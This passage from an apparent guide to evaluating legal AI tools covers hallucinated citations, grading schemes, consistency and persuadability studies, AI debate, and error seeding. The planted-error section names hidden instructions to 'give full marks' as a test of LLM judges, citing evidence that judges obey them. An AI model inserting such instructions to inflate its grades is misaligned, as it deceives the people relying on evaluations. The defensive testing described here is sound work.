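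The first check can mislead an evaluator who only counts search results. Courts that sanction lawyers for citing invented cases often name those cases in their rulings. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that the research service Lexis is adding a notice to decisions that contain these unverifiable citations. A search for an invented case may therefore return a real decision in which a court identifies the case as fake, so the evaluator has to open the cited case itself.

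In March 2026, the $1,128 overtime answer would have passed the first and third checks. It would have failed the second only if the evaluator had looked beyond the Code for a court order.

### Grading correctness and sources separately

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) largely established the practice among legal evaluators of grading these two things separately. They tested three commercial research products that search for legal documents and use a language model to write an answer from them. They publicly registered their 202 questions before running them, to avoid choosing questions that the products were known to fail.

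In one grading scheme, an answer is correct if it is accurate and relevant, and incorrect if it contains any false information. A correct answer is grounded if it cites valid authority for its key claims, misgrounded if the authority it cites does not support them or does not apply, and ungrounded if it cites nothing for them. An answer counts as a hallucination if it is incorrect or misgrounded.

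LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI gave correct and grounded answers to 65 percent of the questions, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research to about 42 percent. Ask Practical Law AI gave incomplete answers to 62 percent because it searched only articles by its publisher's lawyers. Westlaw's product hallucinated on a third of the questions, and the other two on a little over a sixth.

To test the grading, a fourth person graded 48 of the responses using only the written instructions. Her label matched the original on 41 of them, or 85.4 percent (95 percent interval, about 73 to 93 percent), with a kappa of 0.77. The comparison used the final label (accurate, incomplete or hallucinated), so it does not show how well graders agree on groundedness alone.

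An evaluator without an answer key can use the groundedness half of this method, but she has to use the legal meaning of "grounded." Magesh and colleagues count an answer as grounded only if it is supported by authority that governs the question. The computer science definition requires only that an answer follow the documents the system retrieved, so the $1,128 answer would qualify because it follows the printed Code.

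The grader should also list the important claims that have no citation. Westlaw's product sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software wrote the sentence first and then left out citations that had a warning flag. A grader who checked only the citations would have missed the claims most likely to be false.

Vendors used a narrower definition of hallucination. One executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, appeared to count only invented cases, statutes and regulations, and LexisNexis advertised "linked hallucination-free legal citations". Magesh and colleagues point out that, by that standard, a product that linked to *Brown v. Board of Education* in every answer would have a perfect record. Thomson Reuters also objected that the first version of the study, in 2024, had tested Ask Practical Law AI on general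 research, for which the company sold another tool. The researchers then added that tool, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, which hallucinated almost twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

Other objections are stronger. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis's 219, so Westlaw's had more room for false statements. The questions were deliberately difficult, and Magesh and colleagues do not claim that their rates reflect ordinary use. The products have also changed since the spring of 2024, as LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) cautions.

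Later evidence suggests that the problem persists, but it does not include a new rate for these products. LLRX cites a Sixth Circuit decision from April 2026 that found errors in a brief prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel. Demir cites a study of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which invented citations did not consistently become rarer. GPT-5.1 produced them more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024.

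### Invented and misused citations in court

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, created the public tracker that Demir used. The tracker listed 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Hicks reports that most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

The number of new cases is falling. Charlotin recorded 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the first 54 days of the fourth. At that pace, the fourth-quarter total would be about 200. Recent figures may still rise, because a case enters the database only after a court has ruled and Charlotin has found the ruling. He attributes most of the decline to better models and tools.

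The decline may also mean that the remaining errors are harder to spot. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) recounts the Fifth Circuit's observation in February 2026 that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or misstated law.

We can't calculate an error rate from the total because nobody knows how many filings used AI. The total also leaves out most errors that no court noticed. *AI Hallucination Cases* (Charlotin) generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone relied on hallucinated material. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) also counts suspected cases, and reached 100 in October by adding them to confirmed ones.

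### Asking the same question again

To test consistency, the evaluator asks a system the same question in several new conversations and compares the conclusions. If the question has one right answer and the conclusions conflict, at least one is wrong.

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, tested whether models give the same answer when asked the same question repeatedly. They used 500 questions from federal appeals that had split the judges. They had a language model condense each case into its facts and the best arguments for each side, and change the names. They then sent the same text to three models 20 times each, with the settings that should make answers most repeatable, and asked which party should win.

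| Model | Questions with conflicting answers | Answers that matched the court's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 50.4% | 46.4% |

Claude 3.5 was by far the most stable model, but it agreed with the courts no more often than GPT-4o did. It gave the same answer all 20 times on 447 questions, and the published figures imply that it chose the losing side on at least 185 of them. Stability therefore did not predict what the court would decide, though these answers are not necessarily mistakes, because judges had disagreed on these questions.

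A wrong answer can be stable because every run draws on the same training data and finds the same web pages. If those pages give $1,128, all 20 runs will too. Asking a different model is of limited help, since the three models agreed with each other 70 to 79 percent of the time, far more often than they agreed with the courts. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest that the models learned from similar material, or that the summaries favored one side.

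A legal expert also read pairs of conflicting answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers differed in the weight they gave to each argument. Conflicting conclusions on a contested question may therefore both be defensible, but the conflict shows that each answer gave only one of several possible views.

Asking a system the same question repeatedly can also show the highest accuracy it could have. When a question has one right answer, the share of right answers cannot exceed the share of the most common answer. Suppose System A answers each of the company's 72 settled and obscure questions 20 times. It always gives the same answer to 60 of them, and on each of the other 12 it gives one answer 14 times and another 6 times. Its accuracy is at most (60 + 12 × 0.7) / 72, or 95 percent. This method gives no minimum accuracy, because the most common answers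 could all be wrong.

A few runs may not reveal the instability. If a system gives a different answer one time in ten, 20 runs will show it 88 percent of the time, but five runs will show it only 41 percent of the time. The models in the 2025 study are now old, so the company has to test the systems it is considering.

### Changing what should and should not matter

A system may give an identical answer each time a user repeats a question but change its conclusion when the user rephrases it. The evaluator can test for this by changing one part of the wording at a time.

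| Change | Example | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "How little can I pay my office manager and still owe her no overtime?" | The same minimum salary |
| Who is asking | The office manager asks instead of her employer | The same rule, with advice suited to her |
| An immaterial fact | The employer sells shoes instead of furniture | The same conclusion |
| A material fact | The text-message customer lives in Los Angeles, not Chicago | A different account of which court's ruling matters |

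The last row is necessary because a system that ignored the facts and always gave the same reply would pass the other three. Someone with legal knowledge has to choose the changes, since a detail that looks trivial may make another rule apply. For example, moving the employer from Cleveland to Columbus should not affect the federal minimum, but moving it to California makes that state's law apply.

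An easy version of this test is to swap the order of the two parties. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* gave 20 model configurations the same facts and opposing arguments twice, reversing the order of the parties and their arguments the second time. The winning party changed in 11 to 58 percent of the trials, depending on the configuration. Without any arguments, the same configurations gave their most common answer 71 to 97 percent of the time, so for most of them ordinary instability explains only part of the effect.

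The evaluator should count the reversals, because the first party's overall win rate can hide them. GPT-5-nano, at its lowest reasoning setting, changed its decision in 58 percent of the trials, more than the 50 percent expected from coin tosses. Yet it chose the first party 51 percent of the time, which looks unbiased.

### How far an opposing argument moves the answer

An evaluator can also show a system the best argument against its conclusion and see whether it changes its answer. If the system abandons a correct reading because of an invented case, a user who pushes back could end up with a wrong answer. If it keeps its conclusion, it may have good reasons or may be ignoring the argument.

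Suttle and Lillis asked each model to decide their 15 split appeals from the facts alone, then gave it an argument for the other side written by GPT-5.1. The two Gemini 3.1 Pro configurations changed their decision in at most 11 percent of trials. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its larger reasoning budget, changed its decision in 11 percent of trials when given only the new argument, but in 55 percent when the conversation also included its earlier answer. The company should therefore test pushback within a conversation, because that is how its staff will use the system.

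Their main experiment put two advocates against each other. Four models wrote 1,200 arguments, with each model arguing both sides of every case. The researchers then drew opposing arguments at random, always from different models, and asked each judge model to decide the case. If only the merits mattered, every advocate would win about half the time. They measured the departure from that as

p = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

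where m₁ and m₂ are the two advocates' wins in n trials. An advocate that wins 75 of 100 trials gives a p of 0.25.

On average, the stronger advocate won between 58 and 70 percent of the time, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, the range was 63 to just over 90 percent. Every judge model's decisions therefore depended on how well the advocates argued, or on how they wrote, as well as on the case itself.

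Some of that response is desirable, since a judge should listen to a good argument. In all eight head-to-head tests, a model that had seen the arguments from the real case beat the same model without them, though mostly by small margins. This suggests that legal content played some part. Human opinion is a poor guide to how large that part was, because two law graduates who compared 180 pairs of arguments for the same side agreed on which was more persuasive in only 100, when guessing would be expected to produce 90.

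A low persuadability score is also ambiguous. GPT-5-nano at its lowest setting was the least persuadable judge in the two-sided trials, but it changed its decision in about four-fifths of the one-sided ones. That result and its many reversals when the parties swapped places suggest that it could not tell the arguments apart.

### Debate as help for the grader

Even though arguments sway judges this much, letting two AI systems debate in front of a grader who does not know the law may help, because each side has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. A generalist who reads only the $1,128 answer may never learn of the Texas ruling, but an opponent arguing for $684 would mention it.

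Experiments outside law support this under favorable conditions. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two models argued for different answers to a question about a story that the judge could not read. The debaters could quote the story, and software confirmed which quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without help. For judge models, the figures were 76 and 48 percent.

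Part of that gain comes from receiving any information about the story. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) made a fairer comparison with human debaters in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Judges were right 84 percent of the time after a debate and 74 percent after questioning a single expert who might be arguing for the wrong answer. Parrish and colleagues (2022) had found no benefit from debate when each side presented only one argument and could not reply.

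In all three, the story contained the right answer. An obscure legal question is similar if one debater can find the controlling authority and the grader can confirm the quotation. If neither debater knows about the Texas ruling, the grader will not learn of it from the debate. On a contested question, both sides can quote real authority, and the result may depend mostly on who argues better.

The company can reduce that influence by using the same model for both sides, letting each side reply, and checking every quotation. If it uses different models, they should debate twice, swapping sides the second time. A conclusion that wins both debates is less likely to have won because of skill at argument. But if the same model wins both, the grader has learned which model argues better and should not treat either win as evidence about the law.

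### Planting errors to test the graders

Besides checking the answers, the evaluator can test the graders by giving them answers with planted errors and measuring how many they catch. Their catch rate can decide which system wins, as the scoring examples showed. She needs to know the law only for the planted answers, so she can build them from settled questions or from obscure ones whose answers a specialist has confirmed.

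| Planted fault | How to make it | What it means if graders miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Superseded rule | Replace the current figure with one that a court set aside | They do not check whether the law is still in force |
| Missing exception | Delete the requirement that the manager's duties also qualify | They judge what the answer includes and overlook what it omits |
| Wrong authority | Replace the right case with a real one on a similar subject | They confirm that a case exists but do not read it |
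| Empty additions | Add repetition, an invented case, or an instruction to give full marks | Something other than legal quality raises their grades |

Demir's swapped holdings are a useful model for the third row, although Demir used them to test systems that answer questions, not graders. Demir excluded near-duplicates of the right holding, and the replacements were about as close to its wording as the test's ordinary wrong options were. In one example, all six generative models chose the replacement.

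The last row matters most for an LLM judge. Nagl cites evidence that such judges follow instructions hidden in the answers they grade, and concludes that no rubric-based judge is yet robust to manipulation. He also found no study that tested automatic graders of legal answers on defensible alternatives or on errors that follow from an earlier mistake. An evaluator can plant those too, and check whether the grader fails a good answer or deducts points twice for the same mistake.

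The planted answers should match the others in length and style, and graders should not know which they are. Graders who know that some answers contain planted errors may read more carefully than usual, which would make the measured catch rate too high. The batch should also include answers that a specialist has confirmed are sound, because a grader who failed everything would catch every error.

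The catch rate gives a rough estimate of how many real errors remain. Software testers call this method error seeding. Suppose the attorneys catch 12 of 20 planted errors, or 60 percent, and find 18 real errors in the same batch. If real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones, the batch contains about 30 real errors (18 / 0.6), and the attorneys missed about 12 of them. The 95 percent interval for the catch rate runs from about 39 to 78 percent, so the total number of real errors could be from 23 to 47.

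Real errors may well be harder to spot than planted ones, because the evaluator plants only mistakes she can think of. If she has never heard of the Texas ruling, she will not plant $1,128 as an error, and she might even use it in an answer she believes is sound. A specialist who follows recent litigation should therefore help choose the errors.

### When the unexpectedly common answer wins

A survey of lawyers has a similar weakness, because the few who know the controlling rule can be outvoted. Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed a remedy in *A Solution to the Single-Question Crowd Wisdom Problem* (2017). Each person gives an answer and predicts how many others will give each answer. The evaluator then chooses the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that is more popular than people predicted.

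Suppose 100 lawyers say whether a shop needs a permit to put a sign on the sidewalk.

| Answer | Actual share | Average prediction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No permit needed | 60% | 75% | −15 points |
| Permit needed | 40% | 25% | +15 points |

A majority vote chooses "no permit needed", but the surprisingly popular rule chooses "permit needed". The intuition is that lawyers who know of an obscure permit requirement also know that many colleagues have missed it, while those who have never heard of it expect nearly everyone to agree with them.

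Suppose that 40 percent of lawyers will say a permit is needed if it is, and only 10 percent will mistakenly say so if it isn't. A lawyer who is unsure whether a permit is needed will predict a share between 10 and 40 percent, depending on how likely she thinks each possibility is. The average prediction, here 25 percent, must also fall between those figures. The actual share will therefore be above the average prediction if a permit is needed and below it if not.

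This proof assumes that the question has one right answer, that everyone replies honestly, and that the lawyers know roughly how opinion would divide in each possible state of the law. The last assumption is hard to meet. If 8 percent of lawyers hold an eccentric theory and everyone expects only 3 percent to hold it, the rule will select the eccentric theory. People's predictions may also follow their preferences, as the students' predictions of court decisions did in the experiments by Farnsworth and colleagues. A survey also can't find the controlling legal rule if nobody surveyed has heard of it.

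Prelec and colleagues tested the method on questions about US state capitals, general knowledge, the prices of artworks, and whether skin lesions were malignant, which dermatologists judged from photographs. Across all the tasks, it made about 21 percent fewer errors than a majority vote. The dermatologists are the closest match to lawyers, because they were judging difficult cases in their own field. But a contested legal question may have no definite answer, whereas a biopsy can establish whether a lesion is malignant.

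The method also needs many respondents. With 30 lawyers, a share of 40 percent has a standard error of about 9 points, so a gap of 15 points could easily be due to chance. With 100, the standard error is about 5 points. The retail company's three attorneys are far too few, but a bar association or legal publisher could ask its members an obscure question and have a specialist research any surprisingly popular answer.
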